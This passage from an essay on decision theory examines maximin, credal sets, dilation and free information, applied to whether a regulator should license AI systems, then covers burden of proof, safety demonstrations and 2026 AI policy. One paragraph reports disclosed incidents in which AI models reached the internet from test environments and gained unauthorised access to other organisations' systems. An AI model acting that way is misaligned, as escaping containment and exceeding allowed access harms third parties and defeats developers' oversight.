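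Harsanyi was criticising John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) used maximin to argue for principles of justice. Rawls did not recommend the rule for ordinary choices. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three features that, for Rawls, make it plausible:

- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
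- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Stephen Gardiner has since used these conditions to defend precaution in environmental policy. The example of the Chicago job doesn't meet the first two, because the traveller knows roughly how often planes crash and cares a great deal about getting the better job.

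Harsanyi anticipated this defence. He replied that maximin gives sensible advice only when it roughly agrees with maximising expected payoff, and unreasonable advice whenever the two differ substantially. This is hard to test when the probabilities are in dispute. In the licensing case, a regulator maximising expected payoff would license with a prior of 0.5% but hold with a prior of 5%. We have to decide which prior is right before we can say that maximin recommends something different.

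### Maximin in regulation

Sunstein's criticism is more practical. If regulators can remove an uncertain risk of catastrophe for a dollar, they should, and they hardly need a theory to justify it. Real precautions usually cost much more. Sunstein imagines a technology that would yield a net benefit of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, with no way to assign probabilities. Under maximin, regulators would ban it, even though the possible loss is tiny compared with the possible gain.

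As with Harsanyi's jobs, limiting the priors changes the decision. If these are the only two outcomes and the probability of the loss is at most 99%, allowing the technology has an expected payoff of at least $10.1 million, and the maximin regulator allows it.

Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". The licensing case assumes a gain of only 1. If the gain were 50, licensing would have an expected payoff of 12.75 even under the 25% prior, and the maximin regulator would grant the licence without a forecast. So a regulator who uses a bounded credal set takes lost benefits into account, as long as the payoffs include them, but one who compares only the worst outcomes does not, because licensing's worst payoff is −99 however large the gain.

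Sunstein also rejects the common objection that maximin makes sense only for someone infinitely averse to risk, because it assumes that the chooser has probabilities, and under pure uncertainty there are none. He concedes that the objection could work where the probabilities have known limits, such as 0.02% and 0.05%, since an unqualified maximin rule could then require regulators to eliminate a harm they know to be improbable. This concession again applies to the version of maximin that compares worst outcomes. If the rule instead compares lowest expected payoffs, a highest prior of 0.05% gives licensing a lowest expected payoff of 0.95, and the regulator in the licensing case would approve the system.

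He also objects that maximin could exhaust a society's budget. A society might face many potential catastrophes with unknown probabilities, and many other hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, with known probabilities of up to 90%. If it follows maximin and spends heavily on eliminating the potential catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the harms that are almost certain to happen. A limit on the priors helps only if it is low enough, because a long list of hazards, each with one alarming expert estimate, could still use up the budget.

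Sunstein does not conclude that regulators should abandon maximin. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not involve extremely large losses. He doubts that anyone can say whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10% or 60%. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he gives AI as one example.

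### When holding back is dangerous too

The theorem's condition is easy to meet in the licensing case because the payoff from holding is always 0. But Sunstein warns that precautions can create uncertain risks of their own. For example, a delayed AI system might have prevented some other disaster. The table adds this possibility, with an invented loss of 200 if delay is catastrophic.

| State of the world | Payoff of licensing | Payoff of holding |
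| --- | --- | --- |
| System safe, delay harmless | +1 | 0 |
| System catastrophic, delay harmless | −99 | 0 |
| System safe, delay catastrophic | +1 | −200 |
| System and delay both catastrophic | −99 | −200 |

A regulator who compares worst states always holds if only the top two rows are possible, because the theorem applies and forecasts are worthless. If the third row is also possible, the worst payoff from holding is −200, in a state where licensing would have been better, so the theorem's condition fails and forecasts become useful. Without a forecast, always licensing has a worst payoff of −99, and the best worst-case expected payoff from randomising is −66, from licensing with probability 2/3. With the weaker forecaster from the earlier example, who is wrong 10% of the time, licensing only after reassurance has a worst expected payoff of −19.1, in the third row. The forecast is therefore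 worth at least 46.9.

Adding the fourth row makes the regulator insensitive to the forecast again, but now it grants every licence, even when the forecast is alarming. If both the system and the delay are catastrophic, licensing loses 99 and holding loses 200, so any plan that sometimes holds has a worse worst case than always licensing. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* has a parallel result for two treatments whose effects are both uncertain, in which the maximin planner picks the one with the better worst case, whatever the data show. Whether maximin favours restraint therefore depends on which disasters the regulator treats as possible.

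If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the rule gives no guidance. If the −200 becomes −99, every plan loses 99 in the fourth row. No payoff in the table is lower, so licensing, holding and tossing a coin all tie. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that such ties are typical when both options can be arbitrarily bad. Such ties are a serious problem for anyone who applies maximin to human extinction, since extinction is presumably just as bad whether it follows a licence or a refusal.

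Limits on the priors can break the tie. Suppose both losses are 99, and the priors allow a probability of at most 25% for a catastrophic system and 10% for a catastrophic delay. The lowest expected payoff is then −24 for licensing and −9.9 for holding, so the regulator holds if it must choose without a forecast. If the priors instead allow up to 30% for a catastrophic delay, the lowest expected payoff for holding falls to −29.7 and the regulator licenses.

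## When free information makes a maximin decision-maker worse off

A maximin regulator who ignores a free forecast at least loses nothing by receiving it. Critics make the more serious charge that some maximin decision-makers would pay to avoid free information. Good's 1967 theorem shows that nobody with a single prior would do that.

### Good's theorem

Evidence is free, in Good's sense, if getting it costs nothing and leaves the options and their payoffs unchanged. Learning who the murderer is before reading a detective novel isn't free in this sense, because it makes the book less enjoyable. Good's theorem applies to someone who has a single prior, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected payoff. Such a person never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing, and expects to do better if the evidence might change their choice.

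Bradley and Steele illustrate the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds 8 black marbles and 2 white ones, and urn Y holds 2 black and 8 white. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

| | Expected payoff if the urn is X | Expected payoff if the urn is Y | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
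| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who has to choose without knowing the urn gets the highest figure in the last column, 1. Someone who learns the urn first gets the highest figure in each of the other columns, 2.2 for X and 0 for Y. These average 1.1, so the information is worth 0.1.

The proof generalises this. Let f(j, k) be the expected payoff of option j given evidence k, multiplied by the probability of k. Then

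sum over k of [max over j of f(j, k)] ≥ max over j of [sum over k of f(j, k)]

The left side is the value of looking and the right side is the value of not looking. The average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages because someone who looks can still choose the option with the best average every time, and will switch only when another option does better. The theorem concerns expectations before the evidence arrives, so a particular result can still be disappointing. For example, a bettor who learns that the urn is Y goes from expecting 1 to expecting 0.

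### Dilation

Bradley and Steele then change what the bettor knows. Each urn still holds 10 marbles, and 10 of the 20 are black and 10 white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. The probability of drawing black is 1/2 under every prior, because any shortage of black marbles in one urn means an equal surplus in the other. The bet is worth 1, and a maximin bettor takes it.

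If the bettor first learns which urn the marble will come from, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever urn it is. The bet's lowest expected payoff then falls to −1, so the maximin bettor declines and gets 0. A bettor who foresees this expects 1 without the information and 0 with it, and would pay up to 1 not to be told.

The widening of the range from exactly 1/2 to the interval from 0 to 1 is an example of *dilation*. Evidence dilates the probability of an event if, whatever the evidence turns out to be, the updated range strictly contains the original one. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, credit Good with noticing dilation in 1974, and Seidenfeld and Wasserman with investigating it in depth in 1993. In Gong and Meng's own example, a coin decides which of two patients in a clinical trial gets treatment I and which gets treatment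 II. By symmetry, each patient has a probability of 1/2 of improving more than the other. Once the patients know who got which treatment, the probability could be anything, because nobody knows which treatment is better.

*Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* (Caprio and Seidenfeld, 2023) describes an example from Seidenfeld and Wasserman that uses two tosses of a fair coin. Each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but the tosses may be linked in some unknown way, so the probability p of two heads could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. The probability of heads on the second toss is 2p if the first lands heads and 1 − 2p if it lands tails. Both range from 0 to 1.

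Although some experiments are certain in advance to widen a maximin decision-maker's range of probabilities (dilation), Caprio and Seidenfeld prove that none is certain to narrow it under prior-by-prior updating, at least if the range includes its endpoints. Under the highest prior, the possible posteriors average to that prior, so at least one result must leave the top of the range no lower than before. By the same reasoning, at least one result must leave the bottom no higher.

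Good's proof fails for maximin because the worst-case prior changes with the evidence. A bettor who learns whether the urn is X or Y worries that all the black marbles are in the other urn. The worry is reasonable in each case, but the black marbles can't all be in Y and also all be in X.

### A coin toss between two architectures

The same can happen to the licensing regulator. Suppose a developer tossed a fair coin to decide whether to build a system on architecture A or architecture B. One architecture carries a 1.8% risk of catastrophe and the other carries none, but nobody knows which is which. The regulator's credal set allows any probability from 0 to 1 that A is the risky one.

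Under every prior in the set, the coin had an even chance of selecting the risky architecture, so the risk is exactly 0.9%, below the 1% action threshold. Licensing has an expected payoff of 1 − 100 × 0.009 = 0.1, so the regulator grants the licence.

Now suppose the developer offers to reveal which architecture the coin selected. If it selected A, the risk is 1.8% under the prior that assigns probability 1 to A being the risky architecture, and 0 under the prior that assigns probability 1 to A being safe. The lowest expected payoff of licensing is then 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the regulator holds the system back and gets 0. It does the same if the coin selected B. Without the information it gets 0.1, so it would give up as much as 0.1 to have the developer not reveal the result.

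Bradley and Steele explain this by comparing a credal set to a committee. A member who is certain that A is the risky architecture would welcome the information if they were in sole charge, because they would license the system only if the coin had selected B, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But they know that the committee, which decides by maximin, will hold the system back either way, leaving them with 0. Every other member reasons the same way, so the committee votes unanimously for ignorance, even though each member would want the information if they could decide alone.

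The first coin was a hedge, like the coin toss that removes the uncertainty from a bet on Ellsberg's urn B. Learning how the first coin landed takes the hedge away. If the developer could build the system on either architecture, the regulator could get the 0.1 back by tossing a second coin and licensing whichever architecture it selected.

The regulator loses here only because it would have granted the licence without the information. In the original licensing case, it gets 0 by holding the system back, and a forecast changes that decision only if licensing then has a positive expected payoff under every prior, so free forecasts may be useless to it but can't hurt it. The charge of avoiding evidence applies to regulators that have already allowed something, such as one that has approved a group of systems based on their average risk and would rather not find out which systems the risk comes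 from.

### The charge of irrationality

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) take aversion to information as evidence that the preferences behind maximin are irrational. They judge rationality by whether people would stand by their choices after someone had explained what those choices imply. In a 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, they write that a statistician who chose not to look at all the available data "should feel rather embarrassed".

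In the example, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 others, which are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone can win $10 by betting that a ball drawn at random is "red or yellow", which has a probability of exactly 2/3, or that it is "black or yellow", which could have a probability as low as 1/3. The lowest expected payoffs are about $6.67 and $3.33, so a maximin bettor chooses "red or yellow". Now suppose that the bettor learns, before choosing, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the probability of black is at least 1/3, while the probability of red could be 0, so the bettor switches to "black or yellow". A bettor who foresees this switch expects only about $3.33 in the worst case, and would therefore pay up to about $3.33 not to be told. Foreseeing the switch is enough to make the information unwelcome, even though no probability dilates in this example,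 because both bets would be certain to win if the ball were yellow.

A decision-maker who will later abandon a plan is better off foreseeing it. A naive decision-maker, who chooses the best plan without expecting to abandon it, can end up with less than another available option would have given them in every possible case. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also give an example of this. A sophisticated decision-maker, who predicts their own later choices and works backwards from them, is the one who pays to avoid evidence.

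Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people avoid unknown urns out of a habit of suspicion. The habit is sensible in ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet on unknown odds may have rigged them, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider it a mistake in an experiment, where nobody is manipulating the urn. This explanation may suit the laboratory better than the licensing case, since a developer who offers a regulator selected information about its own system could well be trying to influence the decision.

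### Keeping to a plan

The best-known reply is that the regulator could commit to a plan in advance, as Li and Zhou assume. With the information, it would then have four plans to choose from: license in either case, license only if the coin selected A, license only if it selected B, or never license. Their lowest expected payoffs are 0.1, −0.4, −0.4 and 0, respectively. The regulator chooses to license in either case and gets 0.1, as it would have without the information, so learning neither helps nor harms it here.

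*The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, by Ye, generalises this reply. Someone who doesn't check a weather forecast has two plans available, to take an umbrella or not. Checking it adds two more, to follow the forecast or to do the opposite. More informative evidence always allows at least as many plans as less informative evidence, so it can't make things worse for someone who is sure to follow the plan that looked best beforehand. Ye does not claim that a rational person must be resolute in this way, and many philosophers deny it, because resolute people sometimes have to act against their current preferences.

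In the architectures example, once the regulator knows that the coin selected A, keeping to the plan means licensing a system whose risk may be 1.8%, nearly twice the threshold, even though maximin now favours holding it back. This is a failure of *dynamic consistency*, the property that someone who reaches a decision point still wants to do what they planned. An agency may be better able than an individual to bind itself, by publishing a licensing rule and following it. But the officials who sign the licence may not have written the rule, and they will have to defend a decision that their own method of assessment no longer supports.

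*Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi's reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, uses commitment to defend people who refuse evidence. Someone who refuses it chooses with less information, but follows their present preferences instead of later ones they disagree with. On this view, the refusal doesn't reveal a dislike of information, just as buying a risky share with a high return doesn't reveal a love of risk. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had rejected the analogy with a smoker who throws away the cigarettes, because the smoker has a physical urge, whereas an ambiguity-averse person has only a way of thinking about uncertainty, which they could change. Siniscalchi answers that a person who has thought the matter through and kept their preferences has nothing more to be embarrassed about. This answer seems to concede a good deal to the critics when the decision-maker is a regulator, because a public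 body chooses its decision rule and has to justify it to others, so it can't treat the rule as a matter of taste.

The title of Siniscalchi's paper refers to the fact that a theory of choice cannot combine unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and *consequentialism*, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Prior-by-prior updating with maximin keeps consequentialism and gives up dynamic consistency. A rule due to Hanany and Klibanoff keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism, by updating only those priors that allow the original plan to remain the best one. Suppose the regulator in the two-architecture example had planned to license. If it learned that the coin had selected A, it would keep only the priors that put A's risk at 1% or less, and likewise for B. It would then stick to the plan, but only by setting aside the alarming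 priors because they conflict with it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to such distortions, and Siniscalchi shares some of their misgivings.

Another option is to change the credal set. The regulator changes its mind because no prior in the set links the coin to the risk. Suppose it adds priors under which the coin tends to select whichever architecture is risky. The risk then ranges from 0 to 1.8% both before and after the coin toss is revealed, so the regulator holds the system back from the start and has no reason to avoid the information. The larger set satisfies the rectangularity condition mentioned earlier. This restores consistency by making the regulator doubt, without reason, that a fair coin is independent of the architectures.

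Dynamic consistency may not be enough to prevent aversion to information. Li (2015) studies people who care about how information is revealed, and proves that they can be averse to partial information even if they are dynamically consistent. This happens exactly when their preferences have a property Li calls Event Complementarity, which is closely related to ambiguity aversion.

### A rule that never requires ignorance

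Bradley and Steele recommend giving up maximin while keeping the credal set. Their preferred rule permits any option unless some other option has a higher expected payoff under every prior.

They prove that under this rule it is always permissible to look at free evidence. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the option that a given committee member would then choose is permissible, because it is best under at least one prior. So after looking, the committee might act exactly as that member would alone, and by Good's theorem the member expects this to be at least as good as not looking. Not looking therefore can't be better than every possible result of looking. For the committee member who is certain that A is risky, the possible expected payoffs after learning about the coin are −0.4, 0, 0.1 and 0.5, depending on what the committee does, compared with 0.1 for not learning.

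The rule still permits paying a small amount to avoid the evidence. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for credal sets can do better. Such a rule must either lack a complete ranking of options or violate *independence*, the classical condition that maximin weakens to certainty-independence. Violating independence means that a preference between two options can reverse when both are mixed with the same third option, and anyone whose preference reverses in this way will pay to avoid evidence in some situation. The permissive rule lacks a complete ranking instead.

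The permissive rule has a serious drawback for a regulator. In the original licensing case, where the priors disagree, it allows the regulator either to license the system or to hold it back. Anyone who adopted maximin to get a cautious decision would have to get it some other way.

Ye mentions a different attempt, by Das, which proposes a decision rule for people with credal sets and claims that free evidence is valuable only for those who follow it. On this approach, evidence causes trouble in unreflective inquiries, where people revise their beliefs in a way that their present beliefs do not endorse. This explanation may be correct, but a new decision rule doesn't help anyone who wants to keep using maximin.

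### Whether dilation is a mistake

The replies so far accept that the range should widen, but some philosophers think it shouldn't. If the regulator knows today that it will have a range of 0 to 1.8% tomorrow, when it will be better informed, it seems that it should adopt that range now. But that can't be right in general, because the same argument would require someone about to learn the result of the first of the two linked tosses to give up the belief that the second has an even chance of landing heads, even though they know the coin is fair.

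Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, responds that you can defer to your better-informed self without adopting its range of probabilities. You only need to find a bet favourable on the supposition that your informed self finds it favourable under every prior. Molinari proves that everyone who updates prior by prior defers to their informed self in this sense, even when their probabilities dilate. Equivalently, suppose a sealed box contains whichever of two options your informed self definitely prefers, or your own original choice if your informed self has no definite preference. You should never think the box is worse than your original choice.

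In the two-architecture case, the informed regulator has no definite preference, because licensing is better under some priors and worse under others. The box therefore contains the original choice, to license. The regulator loses the 0.1 because, under maximin, disagreement among the priors is a reason to hold the system back. Molinari's result defends credal sets and prior-by-prior updating but does not defend maximin. Molinari admits that supporters of maximin may reject this notion of a favourable bet, and thinks there are independent reasons to reject the rule.

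The wider range also seems to describe the evidence accurately. Before the coin's result was known, the 0.9% figure was exact only because the coin was fair, and it reflected no knowledge of which architecture was dangerous. Once the regulator knows it is dealing with A, its ignorance about A matters. Bradley and Steele likewise don't regard dilation as a good reason to abandon prior-by-prior updating.

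Other ways of updating can avoid dilation but have problems of their own. Gong and Meng compare prior-by-prior updating with two alternatives, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. Under prior-by-prior updating, the upper probability of an event A given evidence B is the highest value of P(A and B)/P(B) under any one prior. Dempster's rule divides the highest value of P(A and B) by the highest value of P(B), even if these come from different priors. The geometric rule does the same with the lowest values to get the lower probability.

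In one of their examples, a boxer is about to fight a wrestler, nobody has any idea who will win, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness to both reports that the coin landed heads if the boxer won and tails if the wrestler did. Prior-by-prior updating dilates the probability of heads from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Dempster's rule leaves it at 1/2, but also gives the boxer a probability of 1/2 of having won, and would do so even if the witness had reported the opposite. It therefore turns complete ignorance about the fight into a precise probability, which is hardly more reasonable than dilation.

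The three prisoners puzzle is worse for the alternatives to prior-by-prior updating. One of three condemned prisoners, chosen at random, will be paroled. Prisoner A asks a truthful guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. Before the guard answers, A's chance of parole is 1/3. After either answer, prior-by-prior updating puts that chance anywhere from 0 to 1/2, because nobody knows which name the guard would choose if both of the others were to be executed. Dempster's rule gives 1/2 after either answer, and the geometric rule gives 0.

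Anyone who follows Dempster's rule here can be made to lose money for certain. Before the guard answers, they think A has a 2/3 chance of being executed, so they will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is executed. Afterwards they think A has a 1/2 chance of parole, so they will pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is paroled. They have then spent $1.05 on two tickets that together will pay exactly $1.

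Neither alternative would help the licensing regulator. The three rules give different results only if the evidence was more probable under some priors than under others, and the coin had an even chance of selecting A under every prior. For the same reason, discarding priors that predicted the evidence badly would not eliminate any.

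## The case for demanding safety demonstrations

Supporters of precaution can accept all of the arithmetic and still think a maximin regulator is right to be indifferent to forecasts, which critics consider a defect in its decision rule. Supporters argue that when a harm is irreversible and nobody can defend a probability for it, a better estimate of the worst case is of little use, and the regulator should instead ask for evidence that rules out the worst case.

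*Possibility-excluding evidence* rules a hypothesis out, or makes it so improbable that every prior in the credal set ends up below the action threshold. *Probability-shifting evidence* changes the probabilities but leaves at least one prior above the threshold. In the licensing case, the dividing line is a likelihood ratio of 33. A forecast can in principle exceed it, and the better of the two forecasters did, with a ratio of 45. Tests are preferable because their error rates are easier to measure. Engineers can plant faults in systems and count how many a test misses. Planted faults may not resemble real ones, but nobody can run even this imperfect check on a forecaster of AI catastrophes.

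### Precautionary principles

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions of the principle. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A regulator that took some affordable precautions could follow this version and still license an AI system. The Wingspread statement of 1998, from a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, is stronger because it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

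This requires proponents to prove safety up to some threshold, where previously opponents had to prove harm up to some threshold. Critics often take it to require absolute certainty, which would stop all progress, but the encyclopedia calls that a misconception. Some versions are absolute, though. In 2003, Peterson proposed that decision-makers rule out any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. A regulator who followed that rule could never license the system, because no finite likelihood ratio lowers 25% to zero.

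Toxicologists often set an acceptable dose for humans by dividing the dose that proved acceptable in animals by a safety factor, usually 100. This factor is a precautionary default, which regulators use until they have adequate information to replace it. It doesn't express a belief that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats. A regulator could treat the 25% prior the same way, keeping it until a test replaces it. This partly answers Savage's complaint about ignoring evidence, since nobody expects a default to change whenever an expert changes their mind. But it doesn't explain why the default should be 25% rather than 5% or 90%. Toxicologists can check their factor against data on how animals and people differ, but AI regulators have no comparable data.

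### Gardiner's conditions applied to AI

Gardiner's 2006 defence of precaution starts with a choice between two options. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot. Option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Maximin recommends B, and most people would agree. As Sunstein points out, A might be the better choice if the chance of being shot were one in ten million, so the example works only if the probabilities are unknown. Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only where the threat is realistic and Rawls's three conditions hold: there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes.

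AI policy lacks reliable probabilities. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory, or a good record of personal judgement. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts let them extrapolate to large ones. The essay finds that all three fail for human extinction through AI. But it draws the opposite conclusion from Gardiner's, arguing that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Its example of such a restriction is a limit on openly released models. Both sides agree that nobody knows the probability, but they disagree about whether the people who want restrictions or the people who would be restricted should have to give way.

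Extinction easily meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. But the guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, and it may not be if holding the system back could itself lead to a disaster.

It is much less clear that anyone should care little about the gains. Gardiner thought climate policy met this condition because the world economy could afford to stabilise emissions. Sunstein finds that implausible even for climate, and the possible benefits of AI are very large. Supporters of precaution can reply that requiring tests only delays those benefits, so the regulator just has to care little about the delay. That claim is more modest, and its plausibility depends on how long the tests take.

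Whether the threat is realistic is also disputed. Sunstein notes that anyone who can dismiss a threat as unrealistic must know something about its probability. One way around this problem is to judge a threat's plausibility by its mechanism. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. These incidents are far less serious than extinction, but they make it harder to dismiss the idea that an AI system might act outside the limits its developers set.

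The conditions have a mixed record. Gardiner offered genetically modified crops, alongside climate change, as a good case for precaution, but Sunstein remarks that this example now looks badly out of date. The example should worry anyone who applies the conditions to AI, because careful people can judge a threat realistic and the lost gains minor, and be wrong about both. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim that the principle matches our intuitions about central cases, arguing that a few varied practices from navigation match them better.

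### Who pays for the evidence

The burden of proof also affects what evidence exists, because a developer knows more about its system than the regulator does and decides which tests to run. *Certified Safe* (2024) gives this asymmetry as one reason why approval regulation suits the most advanced AI models.

If a regulator licenses any system that nobody has shown to be dangerous, the developer has no reason to pay for a rigorous test, because passing gains it nothing and failing loses it the licence. Arcuri (2007), cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that developers in this position might deliberately avoid gathering information. If the regulator instead licenses only systems that have been shown to be safe, a developer who wants a licence has to produce the evidence. Arcuri would divide the burden of proof by having those who want regulation first provide some evidence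 that serious harm is possible.

Developers could try to demonstrate safety with forecasts, which are easy to make and very hard to check. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never announces a figure below 1%. Having a 95% chance of telling from their scores which is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates small risks would therefore go undetected.

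A regulator that licensed systems based on forecasts would also encourage developers to shop around for reassuring ones. Suppose a developer can hire two forecasters, each as good as the better one in the licensing case and with independent errors, and submit only a reassuring forecast. The chance that at least one of them wrongly reassures about a catastrophic system is about 4%, so the ratio drops from 45 to 25, which is below the bar. The developer could similarly repeat a test until the system passes. To prevent this, the regulator has to specify the tests beforehand and see every result, much as regulators of medicines require companies to register trials.

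A high bar can also improve the evidence. A regulator with a single prior of 5% would grant a licence at any ratio above about 5.2, so a developer who wanted to save money would buy evidence of roughly that strength. The maximin regulator refuses a licence at any ratio below 33, so weaker evidence would waste the developer's money. The insensitivity that critics object to therefore gives developers a reason to run stronger tests. This works only if such tests exist and cost less than the licence is worth. If the bar were 9,801, as it is with a 99% prior, developers might give up and produce no evidence.

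### When applying for a licence is itself evidence

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) models a drug company that knows how good its product is and decides whether to pay for the trial the regulator requires. The company's willingness to pay can reveal what it knows.

Suppose that a test costs an AI developer 3 and a licence is worth 50 to it. Safe systems pass with probability 0.9 and catastrophic ones with probability 0.05, a ratio of 18, which is too low for the maximin regulator. But a developer who knows that its system is catastrophic, and cares only about money, expects to lose by applying:

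0.05 × 50 − 3 = −0.5

A developer who knows its system is safe expects to gain 42. If developers always know whether their systems are safe, only safe systems reach the regulator, and even this mediocre test is good enough.

The screening fails if the licence is valuable enough. At a value of 100, the developer of the catastrophic system expects to gain 2 and applies. In general, it stays away only if

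probability of wrongly passing < cost of the test / value of the licence

If the test costs $10 million and the licence is worth $10 billion, the test must pass fewer than one catastrophic system in a thousand. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) applies similar reasoning to medicines and concludes that the average quality of approved drugs depends on companies' rewards and attitudes to risk as well as on the regulator's official error rate.

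Screening also fails if developers don't know that their systems are dangerous. This is probably the more serious problem with AI, since few people would knowingly release a system that might kill them too. If a fraction m of the developers of catastrophic systems believe their systems are safe, they all apply, and the ratio for a system whose developer applies and passes is 18/m. That exceeds 33 only if m is below about 55%, so screening doesn't help a maximin regulator who can't rule out a higher fraction.

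### Guarding against a developer's optimism

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator who has no idea what, if anything, the developer of a new technology will learn about it. The technology is either beneficial or harmful. Both sides start with the same prior, and the developer may privately learn more as it develops the technology. Development is irreversible, and the developer wants at least as much of it as the regulator would want with the same belief, perhaps because other people would suffer part of the harm. The regulator sets taxes that depend on the level of development, and judges each tax scheme by its expected payoff under the worst possible course of the developer's learning.

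They prove that a fixed entry fee with a hard limit on development gives the best guarantee. An invented example shows how it works. Levels of development run from 0 to 10, and the technology has a 90% chance of being beneficial. If it is, developing it to level l gains each side l. If it is harmful, the regulator loses l² and the developer loses half as much. With no further information, the expected payoffs are

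regulator: 0.9l − 0.1l²  
developer: 0.9l − 0.05l²

The regulator would like to stop at 4.5, while the developer would like to stop at 9, where the regulator's expected payoff is 0. The rule puts the limit where the sum of the two payoffs is highest, which is 6, and sets the fee at 3.6, the developer's whole expected gain from going that far. The regulator can then expect at least 1.8 + 3.6 = 5.4, whatever the developer learns. (The limit is above 4.5 because the fee compensates the regulator. If revenue mattered little compared with the harm, the limit would fall towards 4.5.)

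The guarantee holds because a developer who stops before the limit must have become so pessimistic that the more cautious regulator would want to stop too. Without a limit, the regulator is exposed to what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Each stage without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident, enough to continue but not enough to persuade a regulator with the same information. Under some schemes without a limit, the regulator's losses from this are unbounded. The pattern is natural where harms are rare and extreme, as in a pandemic or a financial crash, because each period without a disaster seems to show that the technology is safe.

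If the regulator also learns, the limit should move, but only when the regulator's own beliefs change. The developer's announced confidence has no effect, which is close to what supporters of safety demonstrations want. But this regulator has a single prior about the harm and applies the worst case only to the developer's learning. The model therefore doesn't support judging AI by a 25% prior when most of the credal set is lower. It doesn't support a complete halt either. Because the developer learns only by developing, Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their scheme to a regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out products within limits under supervision, and note that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

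### Where demonstrations are already the rule

In several dangerous industries, companies have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell or operate anything. The table outlines the American rules.

| Field | What the applicant must show | Where probabilities enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | Controlled trials show that the drug works, and its benefits outweigh its risks | A significance threshold, usually 5%, limits how often chance alone would produce such a result |
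| Aircraft | No single failure can cause a catastrophe, and combinations that could are extremely improbable | "Extremely improbable" means about one in a billion per flight hour |
| Nuclear reactors | The plant can withstand a specified set of accidents, with several layers of protection | A common benchmark is at most one accident that damages the core per 10,000 years of operation |

All of these regulators use probabilities. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) treats the significance threshold for drugs as a choice that balances two kinds of error and must allow for how companies will respond to it, and checks its model against public data on drug approvals. Test flights could not verify an aircraft failure rate of one in a billion flight hours, since a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly that long. Engineers instead calculate the rate from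 measured failure rates of parts and assumptions about how failures combine. Those assumptions can be wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification with a flight-control system that one faulty sensor could set off, and two crashes killed 346 people. Even so, these regulators' figures rest largely on counted trials and failures, unlike any estimate of AI catastrophe.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its installation is safe, and the regulator looks for gaps in the explanation. For an AI system, the argument might be that it lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, or that safeguards would contain it even if it tried to cause one. The chance of an unnoticed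 mistake in the argument limits the argument's likelihood ratio, just as the chance that a test is broken limits the test's.

### What AI policy asks for at the end of 2026

Recent American measures and proposals differ in how much they ask a developer to show.

| Measure or proposal | Main condition | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support, before a ban ends | Expert forecast |
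| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary government vetting before release | Unclear, because the criteria are secret |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, auditors and board oversight | Mostly process |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal, November 2026 | Adequate safeguards before AI passes each capability limit | Demonstration |

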